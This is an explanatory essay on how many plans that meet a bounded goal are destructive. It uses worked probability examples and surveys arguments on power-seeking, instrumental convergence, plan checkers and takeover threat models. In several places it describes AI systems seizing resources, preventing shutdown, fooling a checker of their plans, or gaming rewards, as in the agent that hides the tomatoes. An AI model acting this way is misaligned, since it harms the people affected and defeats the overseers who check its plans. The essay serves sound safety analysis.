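# How Many of the Plans That Meet a Bounded Goal Are Destructive

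## Bounded goals, indifferent agents and the share of destructive plans

A bounded goal is one that an agent can meet in full, after which more effort or resources add nothing. Such goals appeal to AI safety researchers because an agent that has a single limited task seems to have little reason to take over anything. But most goals can be met in many ways, some of them seriously harmful, and an agent indifferent to everything except success has no reason to avoid those. How dangerous such an agent is therefore depends on the share of successful plans that are destructive, and estimates of that share range from almost none to almost all.

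### One task and its plans

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to free 20 gigabytes on a shared drive by 6 p.m. A plan is a sequence of actions the agent could carry out. One plan is to empty the trash folder and remove old installation files. Another is to compress a batch of video recordings. A third is to delete the folder with the only copy of the firm's accounts, which takes up about 20 gigabytes. A fourth is to use an administrator's password that someone left in a text file, take storage away from other departments and keep the surplus in reserve. All four plans would leave 20 gigabytes free by the deadline.

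The goal is bounded, since a 21st gigabyte adds nothing, but that alone does not make the agent stop. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why with the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. In its version, the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise, and it maximises its expected score. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or its memory may be faulty. Each extra bucket slightly raises the probability, so it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. An agent built the same way and working on the shared drive would keep deleting files in case the storage meter was wrong.

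A satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that meets a set threshold, does not have this problem. The satisficing broomstick accepts any course of action with an expected score of at least 0.95, so it can find one, carry it out and do no more. But as Arbital points out, a plan that floods the whole workshop also meets the threshold, and so does a plan that fills the cauldron and destroys the world after one o'clock. The threshold does not determine which of the acceptable plans the agent carries out.

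An indifferent agent has no preference among the plans that meet its goal. A satisficer need not be indifferent. It might break ties by choosing the plan that takes the least effort or disturbs the fewest files, and either rule would probably spare the accounts most of the time.

### Why the chance of harm equals the destructive share

An indifferent agent still ends up doing something, so something other than preference has to select the plan. It may be the order in which plans turn up in a search, a random draw, or habits left over from training. A weighting expresses this in numbers: it is a rule that says how much each plan counts, for example equally, by shortness, or by how likely a person would be to choose it. A destructive plan is a plan that meets the goal but causes serious harm its users did not want. The destructive share is then a fraction:

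destructive share = (weight of the destructive plans that meet the goal) ÷ (weight of all plans that meet the goal)

This fraction is also the agent's chance of doing harm. Suppose the agent draws plans one at a time, each with probability equal to its weight, and carries out the first that meets the goal. Let S be the probability that a draw meets the goal, and D the probability that it meets the goal destructively. The agent settles on a destructive plan at the first draw with probability D, at the second with probability (1 − S) × D, at the third with probability (1 − S)² × D, and so on. These probabilities add up to D ÷ S, which is the destructive share.

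If one draw in ten would free the 20 gigabytes, and one in 5,000 would free them by destroying something important, the agent does harm in one task out of 500. Destructive successes are rarer than that among all the plans the agent considers, but the nine draws in ten that fail don't count. The share can also grow without any new destructive plan appearing. If S falls from 10% to 0.1% because the harmless routes have closed, and D stays the same, the share rises from 0.2% to 20%.

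The share of destructive plans equals the probability that an indifferent agent chooses one only if the plans are weighted by how likely the agent is to find them. Counting every plan equally gives the wrong probability for an agent that finds short plans first. The share also leaves out harm from plans that fail and from harmless plans that go wrong by accident, so it measures only the danger that comes from indifference.

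### Plans that gain power and plans that wreck something

Of the two destructive plans for the shared drive, the one with the administrator's password gains power, because it leaves the agent with more storage and authority than the task needed. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns plans like this on a far larger scale. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that agents much more intelligent than people, if their objectives were problematic, would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over humans as a means to those objectives. Even an errand can give an agent some incentive to seek power. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on what makes an agent count as pursuing a goal, uses the stock example "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to explain why an AI might prevent people from turning it off.

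Deleting the accounts frees space, which is one way to finish the job, but otherwise gains the agent nothing. A flooded workshop is the same sort of harm, as is a vase that a robot knocks over on the shortest route across a room. The difference matters for safeguards because an alarm on the use of administrator passwords would catch the power-gaining plan but could miss the deletion. Deleting the accounts may need only permission to delete files, which the agent must have to do the job at all.

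The scale of a plan's damage is a separate matter from whether the plan gains power or wrecks things. The loss of one firm's accounts is local damage, serious for the firm but perhaps repairable from bank records. A catastrophe harms people on a scale that nobody can repair, with human extinction as the extreme. A power-gaining plan such as stealing the password might cause only minor trouble for an IT department, and an agent with enough means could do catastrophic damage without wanting power at all. *Defining a limited satisficer*, a forum post on how to build safer satisficers, suggests a test for this second possibility: give the agent hypothetical destructive powers that take no resources to use, and see whether it would kill all humans with them. An indifferent agent would sometimes fail, because the deaths would not count against a plan even if they did nothing to help it.

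### How small a small share has to be

A destructive share of one in a thousand sounds low. For a single task it may well be. An agent that people find useful, however, will carry out many tasks. If each has the same destructive share d, and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one destructive plan in n tasks is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. Over 1,000 tasks the formula gives:

| Destructive share | Chance of at least one destructive plan | Expected number of destructive plans |
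|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 99.3% | 5 |

So at 0.1% harm is more likely than not, and at 0.5% it is close to certain.

Independence is a strong assumption here, since copies of one AI model share their habits. At the opposite extreme, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model chooses destructively every time, and otherwise it never does. The chance of any harm over 1,000 tasks is then only 0.1%, but if there is harm, it occurs in all 1,000. The expected number of destructive plans is one in both cases. Real agents presumably fall somewhere in between, with destructive plans much more common on some kinds of task than on others.

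The tolerable share of destructive plans depends on the scale of the harm. A firm with good backups might accept one lost folder in a thousand tasks and learn from it, but nobody can use a catastrophe as a learning exercise. Suppose that AI agents around the world carried out a billion independent tasks a year, and that some catastrophic plan could meet the goal of each one. Keeping the yearly chance of catastrophe below 1% would then require an average catastrophic share below about one in a hundred billion. Counting catastrophic plans in tests could not establish such a low share, because even a million trials without one are compatible with a share of a few in a million. Confidence that the share is low enough would have to come from an argument about how agents select plans.

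### The Outcome Pump

Much of this discussion draws on a thought experiment that involves no AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine and resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you set the outcome to heads and toss a coin, you will see heads. The device has no mind or malice, and it draws from all possible futures and keeps one only if it fits the wish.

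In the story, your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you can't reach her because you are in a wheelchair. You can't give the pump instructions in English, so you point its sensors at a photograph of her and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. You try again with a rule against explosions, and she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button that makes a reset almost certain if you press it, but a flaming beam kills you before you can reach it.

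A pump that resets until the wish comes true works like the indifferent agent that draws plans until one succeeds, so the same fraction applies. Suppose, with invented figures, that without the pump a fire crew would bring the mother out alive with probability 20%, she would fall to her death with probability 2%, and an explosion would throw her out with probability one in a million. A pump set only to get her outside would kill her about 9% of the time, nearly always by a fall, and would blow up the building about once in 220,000 uses.

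The wish in the story, however, is unbounded. More distance is always better, so the pump favours violent exits over ordinary ones. How strongly it favours them depends on the reset probabilities. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a 99% reset probability for heads and 1% for tails shifts the odds of a fair coin to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. On the invented figures, the pump would have to be 200,000 times as likely to keep an explosion as to keep a rescue before the two outcomes became equally likely. The explosion therefore depends a good deal on the wish being open-ended, which makes the story weaker evidence about bounded goals than it first appears.

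The example of the fall from the window does apply here. Yudkowsky observes that people do not even consider plans to which they assign extreme negative value, so a request feels safer to the person making it than it is. The wisher also cannot list every exception in advance, because the mother's health, her state of mind and the lives of her rescuers all matter. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a note of May 2024 he wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest full description of them, and that it makes no claim about whether a superintelligent machine could understand those values. The essay gives good reason to believe that destructive routes exist for almost any wish and that no short list of prohibitions will exclude them all, but it does not estimate what share of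 the possible routes are destructive.

### Instrumental convergence and the share

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to take the same steps, such as gaining resources. These steps help the agent achieve its goal, so it needs no separate drive to take them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad credits the idea to Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012).

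This claim counts goals, so it doesn't show that most successful plans are dangerous. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* offers a rough test that considers a very large set of goals that can be written as short computer programs, and calls a type of plan convergent if at least 90% of the best plans for those goals belong to it. The test looks only at the best plan for each goal, and one of the entry's examples shows why this matters for satisficers. A $20,000 plane ticket and a $400 one would both get you to San Francisco, and an agent with other uses for its money buys the cheaper one. An agent that only has to reach San Francisco, and is indifferent to everything else, accepts either.

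Instrumental convergence could therefore be true of maximisers even if only a small share of the plans that meet a bounded goal were destructive. Convergence is itself disputed. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of its leading defences establishes it in a form strong enough to support the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity. If he is right, plans that gain power are less of a worry, but the deleted accounts and the fall from the window remain concerns, since neither depends on convergence.

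There are three main views of how large the destructive share is. The first is that destructive plans dominate. Rob Bensinger (2023) defends this view for superhumanly ambitious technological goals in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, where he argues that a random plan that succeeded would very probably kill everyone. The second is that most acceptable plans for a bounded goal are mundane, like emptying the trash folder, and only a small share are destructive. The third is that no share exists until someone says how to weight the plans. Alex Turner (2026) takes this view in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, which separates convergence across goals from convergence across successful plans.

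## The case that most plans for a hard goal are destructive

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that someone could write in a formal language, weighted by length. You know only that carrying out the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing fast-running whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain. He expects that executing the plan would, with very high probability, kill all humans.

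The goal in this example is bounded, because a plan either produces a working emulation or doesn't, and the wish requires only one. So Bensinger's claim is about the share of plans that are destructive, for one weighting and for the most catastrophic kind of harm. He says the vast majority of such plans are lethal, not all of them.

One of his three reasons is that the task requires dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how to emulate a human brain, so a successful plan usually has to include gaining a lot of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things. On its own, this shows only that the plan would make a catastrophe possible. A laboratory that can make a vaccine may also be able to make a pathogen and never do so.

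The other two reasons explain why a plan would use those abilities against people. First, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering as many resources as possible and removing potential threats. This is instrumental convergence applied to plans instead of goals. Second, humans are both a resource and a threat. Our bodies, food, water, air and sunlight are matter and energy that a plan could use for something else, and people could get in the way, for instance by building a rival superintelligent AI that carries out a different plan. If humans were neither, a plan that gathers many resources might do nothing worse than create a very large company.

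Bensinger thinks the conclusion surprises people because nearly all the impressive plans they have seen came from other humans, whose values and ways of thinking overlap heavily. He also argues that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of people like the mathematician John von Neumann, though he adds in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He extends this to systems that learn by imitating people, and expects that one able to invent brain emulation would be an alien process that is good at imitation, not a human with some noise added. One could accept his claim about random plans and reject his claim about AI systems. Alex Turner's criticism, that the answer depends on how the plans are weighted, applies to the claim about random plans.

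### Few bits for resources, many for human values

Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, who makes nearly the same claim about a cure for cancer. Wentworth says that if we listed all the plans that might cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, most of the plans that might work would involve acquiring resources. They would also involve consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their results, not the ethical theory. Most of them would acquire the resources in a way that is unfriendly to human values. He reasons that consequentialism, with the resource-seeking that comes with it, takes few bits to specify, while human values take a great many.

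A bit is one yes-or-no choice. Under the usual way of weighting texts by length, each extra bit halves the weight, because there are twice as many possible texts one bit longer. Suppose a plan includes getting hold of a thousand laboratories, and spelling out which ways of getting them people would accept takes 20 more bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary computer text. The restricted plan then has about a millionth of the weight of the unrestricted one (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A description of human values would presumably take far more than 20 bits, and Yudkowsky's argument that no short list of prohibitions covers everything people care about also supports this.

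This calculation compares only plans that seek resources on a large scale. A plan to test existing drugs in hospitals that already run trials does little that could hurt anyone, so making it harmless doesn't require a full description of human values. Wentworth would presumably answer that such a plan won't cure cancer. The argument from bits therefore depends on the prior claim that modest plans fail.

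A commenter under the dialogue argues that we should expect modest plans to fail, or at least to be very long, because reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. Consider a research programme of 30 experiments, each with two possible results and a different next step for each result. A complete plan would need more than a billion branches (2³⁰). A far shorter plan is to do the experiments and let a capable reasoner decide what to do after each result. Weighting plans by length strongly favours the shorter one. That plan contains an agent, so whether it is destructive depends on what the agent is trying to do. The commenter isn't sure that cancer is a problem of this kind, and allows that a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

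Arnold and Wentworth argue that oracles, meaning AI systems that only answer questions, can produce dangerous plans without taking any action themselves, because searching for plans that work is enough to favor the dangerous ones. In Arnold's paraphrase, Wentworth thinks the space of plans is exponentially large, most plans fail, and most of those that work do so by seeking power. He therefore doesn't expect that about half of 100 plans from an oracle would be reasonable, as he thinks a lot of people imagine.

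### How rare plans come to dominate the successes

Bensinger and Wentworth both rely on selection. Plans that seize resources could be rare among all plans but common among the successful ones. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that one plan in every 1,000 seizes resources, meaning it takes money, computers or control that nobody agreed to hand over. Half of these plans succeed. The other 999 plans are ordinary.

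When the goal is hard, an ordinary plan might succeed only one time in 10,000. Out of 10 million plans, 10,000 seize resources, and 5,000 of those succeed. The remaining 9,990,000 are ordinary, and 999 of them succeed. So 5,000 of the 5,999 successful plans, or about 83%, seize resources, although only 0.1% of all plans do.

If the goal is easy enough that an ordinary plan succeeds one time in five, the same 5,000 plans that seize resources succeed, but so do 1,998,000 ordinary ones. The share of successful plans that seize resources falls to about 0.25%.

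In general, if a fraction r of plans seize resources, these succeed with probability q, and ordinary plans succeed with probability p, then

share of successes that seized resources = rq ÷ (rq + (1 − r)p)

With r at one in 1,000 and q at one half, the share depends on p as follows:

| Chance that an ordinary plan succeeds | Share of successful plans that seized resources |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.25% |
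| 1 in 100 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.8% |

As with the shared drive, the share rises only because ordinary plans drop out.

The table probably makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it holds q at one half however hard the goal becomes. Emulating a brain would be difficult even with a stolen data centre, and people would try to get the data centre back. If seizing resources led to success only one time in 1,000, and ordinary plans succeeded one time in 10,000, the destructive share would be about 1%. So the argument needs more than a hard goal. It also needs seizing resources to improve the odds of success by a large factor, which is plausible for a project limited by money or computing power and less so for one that still needs a new idea.

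The starting fraction matters just as much. If only one plan in a million seized resources, the 83% would fall to about 0.5%. Neither Bensinger nor Wentworth gives a number for this fraction or for the two success rates.

Seizing resources also isn't necessarily destructive. Seizures make up about 83% of the successes in the hard case, but if one in ten of them did serious harm, harmful seizures would make up only about 8%. Bensinger's point that humans are both a resource and a threat is meant to show why seizing resources would lead to serious harm, and it is most convincing for plans that take nearly everything.

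### What changes when the goal is bounded

A bounded goal weakens these arguments less than one might expect, since brain emulation and a cure for cancer can both be finished. Such tasks require dangerous abilities because they are difficult, whether or not the agent would stop afterwards. Freeing 20 gigabytes on the shared drive doesn't require those abilities, because it needs no new technology.

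How much extra resources matter depends on how the agent chooses its plan. Suppose that ordinary plans succeed 95% of the time and plans that seize resources succeed 99% of the time. An agent that maximises its chance of success picks a seizing plan every time, even for a bounded goal, just as the broomstick keeps pouring water. If an agent instead picks at random among successful plans, and one plan in 1,000 seizes resources, the four extra percentage points raise its chance of picking a seizing plan only from 0.1% to 0.104%. For that agent, Bensinger's point about resources matters much only if ordinary plans nearly always fail.

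A bounded goal weakens his claim that humans are a resource more than it weakens his other two reasons. An emulation needs a finite amount of computing and energy, and a plan that took only that amount would not need everyone's food and sunlight. Plans that take far more can still succeed, and an indifferent agent wouldn't avoid them, but beyond some point the extra resources don't make them more likely to succeed.

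Wentworth's argument about bits suggests the reply that "take resources" is a shorter instruction than "take resources until there are enough, then stop". If the stopping rule added ten bits, plans with a limit would get about a thousandth of the weight of plans without one. This is a reason to expect overshoot if plans are weighted by length, but not much reason to expect it from an agent that finds plans in some other way.

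The argument that humans are a threat is stronger. People can interrupt a project before it is finished, and they are more likely to try if it is long and alarming. But an agent with a bounded goal only has to prevent interference until it is done, and hiding or lying might be enough. It therefore seems easier to argue that most plans for a hard bounded goal do serious harm than that most kill everyone.

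This leaves open how hard a goal has to be before most plans for it are destructive. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised that question in the comments on Arnold's dialogue by listing tasks that range from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy.

### Whether a checker could find the rare good plans

In the dialogue, Arnold considers the obvious remedy of reading the oracle's plans and rejecting the unfriendly ones. He worries that people may be unable to tell which plans are unfriendly, and that they would have to read a great many before they reached a good one.

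In *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, a page of one user's comments on the forum LessWrong, jsteinhardt doubted that the rarity of good plans is by itself a serious obstacle to finding one. Each bit of selection halves the field. If 1% of plans are good, finding one takes about 7 bits, or 128 draws. If only 0.00000001% are good, it takes about 33 bits, or 8.6 billion draws. jsteinhardt saw no clear qualitative difference between 7 bits and 33, provided that some method can distinguish good plans from bad ones.

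Another user, habryka, replied that the method might be slow. If a person has to think for ten hours about each plan, and one plan in 100 million is good, it takes on the order of 100,000 years to find a single plan to approve. (At 8.6 billion draws it would take nearly 10 million years.)

But people don't have to judge every plan by hand, and jsteinhardt proposed training a neural network to imitate human judgements and using it to guide the search. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way. If people had only told the system whether each backflip succeeded, it would have had almost nothing to learn from, since early attempts all fail. Instead, people compared pairs of attempts and picked the better one, so the system could learn even from failures. For plans, jsteinhardt suggested that people could also mark which part is bad, and that a sophisticated system might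 predict their verdicts without having seen an approved example.

jsteinhardt conceded that 33 bits was far too optimistic an estimate of the problem's size, and gave a 50% confidence interval of 1,000 to 100,000 bits. Even 1,000 bits would require about 10³⁰¹ random draws, more than any computer could ever make, so the proposal depends entirely on guided search.

habryka argued that the solutions to many problems are easy to check but hard to find. One example is reversing a hash function, which scrambles a text into a short code. You can check a guess instantly, but a guess that is almost right produces a code no closer to the target, so it doesn't help you find a better guess. Similarly, it is easy to see that a self-driving car has crashed and hard to build one that never does. habryka also suspected that a system proposes dangerous plans because those are the plans that work, in which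 case steering it away from them could remove much of its ability. In reply, jsteinhardt narrowed the claim to the large majority of problems that come up in machine learning. habryka was unsure whether finding safe plans for hard goals is one of those problems.

The disagreement is about whether near misses help a search find safe plans. They should for some kinds of harm, such as the side effects of a cancer treatment, where a milder treatment is visibly better than a severe one and a search can move toward it. A similar signal is harder to identify for a plan that looks fine until the agent it involves has enough power to ignore people.

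Near misses don't help if the checker misjudges them, which is Arnold's other worry. One commenter in the exchange calculated how the ratio of harmful to good plans affects a checker that wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, the checker approves 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. If there are 10⁵⁰, it approves 10⁴⁴ harmful plans for each good one.

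jsteinhardt replied that people can check twice and combine several sources of information, so one checker's error rate does not set a limit. That is right if the errors are independent. Suppose there are 10 billion harmful plans for each good one. A checker that misses one in a million approves 10,000 harmful plans for each good one, and a second, independent checker that is equally accurate reduces that to one harmful plan for every 100 good ones. But if the second checker shares some blind spots with the first and misses a tenth of what the first one missed, 1,000 harmful plans still get through for each good one. The commenter expected errors to be correlated in this way, particularly in complex domains.

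Plans from a capable system also differ from random plans, which may get past a checker by luck. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, considers a program that estimates how likely an AI model's output is to be catastrophic, and warns that a model smarter than this program could find ways to fool it. Even without any intent to deceive, a strong search for plans that the checker approves will find both good plans and bad ones that the checker approves by mistake. Arnold wonders whether training an oracle to give only reasonable-seeming plans would produce deceptive ones.

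In the worked example, a checker that passed every ordinary plan and missed 1% of the seizing ones would cut the share of seizing plans from 83% to 4.8%. If ordinary success were a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, the share after checking would be back at 83%. Harder goals therefore require a better checker, and they also make checking more difficult. Someone reviewing a plan to free space on the shared drive can read the list of files it deletes. If the commenter on Arnold's dialogue is right about plans for hard goals, the main step in such a plan is to let a reasoner decide, and the reviewer would have to predict what the reasoner will do.

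## The case that most acceptable plans are mundane

Most people want help with tasks like booking a delivery or filling an order, rather than hard ones like emulating a brain. These everyday tasks can be done in several known ways that nearly always work. In the earlier calculation, plans that seize resources made up only about 0.25% of the successes on an easy task. Defenders of the mundane view think the true figure for everyday tasks is usually even lower, because seizing power is slow and difficult and gains an agent with a bounded goal almost nothing.

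### Extra steps and resistance

Suppose an agent runs a paperclip factory and has an order for 10,000 paperclips by Friday. The steel is in the warehouse and the machines work, so the agent can check the stock, set up a machine, run it, inspect a sample and box the paperclips. If each of these five steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

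In another plan, the agent takes over the steel industry first. It still has to make the paperclips, so this plan contains the same five steps, plus others such as breaking into computer systems, moving money and keeping the police away. With 50 extra steps, each as reliable as the first five, the plan works 33% of the time. That estimate is generous, because disabling an army is less routine than bending wire. If the extra steps each work 80% of the time, the plan succeeds about once in 78,000 attempts.

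A competent agent can retry a failed step, so this multiplication exaggerates how quickly long plans fail. But the agent gets fewer retries when people resist. It can clear a jammed machine as often as it likes, but people who notice a theft change the locks, warn others and try to switch the agent off. If a takeover fails, the agent also loses the chance to make paperclips in the ordinary way.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 tries to seize power, one in 100 of those succeeds, and ordinary plans succeed 90% of the time. About one in 90,000 successful plans would then involve seizing power. The one in 100 is a guess, and a system far more capable than people would do better. But even if every attempted seizure succeeded, the share would rise only to about 0.11%. When ordinary plans usually work, the share depends mostly on how often the agent considers seizing power.

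### What excess is worth to a bounded agent

The rarity of takeover plans doesn't restrain an agent that maximises its chance of success, but the risk of failure might. Suppose such an agent has to collect 100 stamps. It has them, but it thinks there is one chance in a billion that it has miscounted. Taking over the world might let it guard and recount the stamps forever, but this would raise its chance of success by at most one in a billion. If one takeover attempt in 1,000 fails, and the agent loses its stamps when that happens, an attempt would lower its chance of success overall, so it does better not to try.

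Unlike the bounded agent, an agent that wants as many stamps as possible would choose a 1% chance of turning the planet into stamps over 100 stamps for certain. It isn't clear that more intelligence makes the bounded agent more dangerous. A smarter agent may find a more reliable takeover plan, but it may also be more certain how many stamps it has, so it would gain less from a takeover.

This comparison depends on the ordinary plan being nearly certain to work. If it worked only 60% of the time, a maximiser would choose the takeover, which works 99.9% of the time. The argument also doesn't rule out precautions like the broomstick's extra buckets, which don't put its goal at risk.

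Thorstad makes a related point about degrees of power. Most people are glad to earn a monthly wage, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. He argues that even if power is useful for an agent's goals, it doesn't follow that the agent would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. He explains people's restraint partly by their concern for fairness and other people's welfare, which an indifferent agent lacks. The point about degrees still applies to such an agent, because filling an order for 10,000 paperclips might take a little more steel but hardly the whole steel industry.

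### Rules that make takeover harder

In arguments about safe goals, someone often proposes a goal that sounds harmless, and a critic describes how a superhuman AI could meet it and still kill everyone. The first person adds a rule, and the critic finds a way around it. After a few rounds the first person gives up, and onlookers conclude that no goal is safe.

That conclusion also assumes that the probability of a takeover stays high however many rules people add. The probability might instead fall with each rule, from 99% to 90% to 80%, and adding rules would then be more like debugging a program. Loopholes might remain, but each could be much harder to use than the last. An early AI system might then be capable enough to take over without the rules but not with them.

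For example, an agent with a paperclip goal could be limited to making at most a million paperclips, spending less than $10,000 and taking no more than a year, and forbidden to cause any deaths or shorten people's lives by more than a decade. The deadline prevents it from hiding for 20 years while it grows stronger. The rule against deaths excludes runaway machines and makes subjugation very difficult, because the agent would have to do it without killing anyone. If subjugating each person carried a one-in-a-billion risk of killing them, the chance of subduing eight billion people without a death would be about 0.03%.

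Rules like these can also make an agent less useful. An agent that considers only the next minute can't plan a research programme, and some large problems may not divide into small bounded ones. For a modest job like the paperclip order, though, the limits hardly matter, because the agent doesn't need more than a year or a bigger budget to get a million paperclips. The argument also assumes that developers can get an agent to adopt the goal they wrote, which is a separate difficulty.

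### Amodei's objection to the single-minded planner

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects that arguments for inevitable power-seeking assume a model that focuses on one narrow goal and works out whatever means would achieve it. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they train on, and later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

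On this argument, the destructive share depends on which plans an agent is likely to think of. People fill paperclip orders by running a paperclip machine, so if an agent's habits come from records of how people work, plans to seize the steel industry may be far rarer than one in 1,000.

Amodei rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. But he still expects some of the strange behaviours that models develop to be coherent and destructive, at first toward individuals and perhaps eventually toward humanity. For example, a model might decide that it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat every other player.

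Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that the worry about power-seeking doesn't depend on an AI having a single goal. Power helps with almost any goal or mixture of goals, and an agent that follows rules or virtues might also conclude that it should become more powerful. He expects the psychological complexity of current models to fade as they become more capable, because he thinks it compensates for their limits.

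A commenter on Mowshowitz's post quotes a similar answer from Yudkowsky, who says that a superintelligence wanting paperclips and staples would behave just like one wanting only paperclips. The commenter explains that the agent's desires level off at different rates, so almost everything eventually goes to the one that levels off most slowly. This is a good reply to Amodei's point about the number of goals, but it assumes the agent has some desire that more resources always satisfy a little better. An agent that wants exactly 10,000 paperclips and 10,000 staples has no such desire. The reply does show that an agent has to be bounded in everything it wants, because if 99 of its goals are bounded and one isn't, that one determines what it does with the rest of the world.

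Another critic of the essay argues that a system with no tendency to seek power would be too weak to do what people want from powerful AI. A defender of Amodei's position replies by describing a programming agent that fully understands how conquering the world could improve its chances of finishing some software. It just writes the code, because training has shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code gets written. The defender admits that people both act on trained habit, as experts in established fields mostly do, and reason backward from a goal, without which nobody could have reached the Moon. Amodei's position seems stronger for ordinary bounded tasks, where good habits exist to copy, but his critics have the better case for tasks nobody has done before.

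### Subgoals and the state of the kitchen

Wentworth expected most plans for curing cancer to acquire resources in unfriendly ways, but he has also given a reason to expect restraint. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), he and David Lorell compare terminal goals, which an agent has for their own sake, with instrumental goals, or subgoals, which only help it reach something else.

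Their example is a cook who cares only about baking one chocolate cake, and doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. If the cook has to go out for cocoa powder, the oven, the eggs and the milk all matter during the trip, because the cake can't be made without them. Fetching cocoa therefore comes with limits that nobody had to write down.

The cook faces more limits when the cake is itself a subgoal of running a restaurant. The cook doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense to preserve tools and ingredients. It also makes sense to put the eggs back in their usual place, where other cooks can find them. A cook who cared only about this cake might take all the clean plates and counter space, but one who cares about the restaurant keeps them available for the others. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI whose goals are all subgoals like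 this one, so that it avoids interfering with what many other goals require.

This is compatible with Wentworth's earlier view. Resources are useful for most goals in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the agent needs other people to have them too. An agent whose only goal is to cure cancer has no reason to leave hospitals working afterward, while an agent that pursues the cure as part of a larger goal does. The argument from bits also changes for a subgoal, because the larger goal supplies many of the limits that someone would otherwise have to spell out.

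But the larger goal limits an agent only in ways that serve that goal. Wentworth and Lorell say that the restaurant's cook might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope that an AI could avoid such harm by respecting the resources that all kinds of goals require. One commenter doubted this and expected such an agent to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that the agent would do so only if that didn't interfere with a wide variety of other goals. Another commenter said that a cook's habits do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches, so the agent may still need some reason to care about whoever shares its surroundings.

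The example also raises a problem for bounded goals. An agent whose only goal is to finish one task is like the first cook. Because its goal is bounded, it has no reason to take more steel than it needs, but once it has boxed the order, it also has no reason to look after the factory or anything else that is left.

### Short routes that wreck something

So far the argument concerns plans that gain power. Many destructive plans gain none, and these are often shorter than the careful ones.

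Suppose an agent has to install a security update on a firm's server by midnight. A careful plan has six steps: ask the staff to log off, make a backup, test the backup, install the update, restart the server and check that everything runs. A careless plan has only two, installing the update and restarting. If every step works 98% of the time, the careful plan succeeds 89% of the time and the careless one 96%. Multiplying the success rates of the steps made takeover look hopeless, but here it makes the plan that skips the backup look better than the careful one.

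Resistance doesn't prevent much of this damage either. People fight a takeover when they see it, but nobody objects to a missing backup until the data are gone. Staff might object to being logged off, but asking them is the step most likely to delay the job, and an agent that skips it avoids the objection. The same applies to overriding a lock or deleting a file that is in the way. The agent usually already has the access it needs.

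Updating without a backup doesn't always destroy data. Suppose half of the successful plans skip the backup, and one in 50 of those loses important data. Then 1% of successful plans are destructive, about 900 times the share that seize power in the factory example (one in 90,000). These figures are invented, but the argument about extra steps gives no reason to expect lower ones.

Breaking ties by least effort would probably spare the accounts on the shared drive, but it offers little protection here. When extra steps are what make a plan safe, this rule selects against it.

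Thorstad describes several trained systems that found short routes of this sort. An agent that lost points for every unwatered tomato it could see learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another was meant to stack a red block on a blue one, but its score depended on the height of the red block's top surface, so it turned the red block on end and let it fall. Thorstad argues that such examples come nowhere near showing that an AI would disempower humanity, and that many depend on very simple systems. They are more worrying as evidence of local harm, because the first agent lost no points when the tomatoes died and needed no power over anyone to cause this harm.

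Thorstad also discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system looking for a cancer cure as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can test its drugs. When Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan when asked. This is some evidence that a machine would not take its goal crudely literally, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do in a laboratory under a deadline. Russell's plan is also a poor example of a short route, since reaching eight billion people takes many steps and would meet fierce resistance. Both problems are avoided in a smaller version, where the system enrols a few hundred patients in a trial without telling them and so saves the time needed to get their consent.

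### What is left for reckless agents

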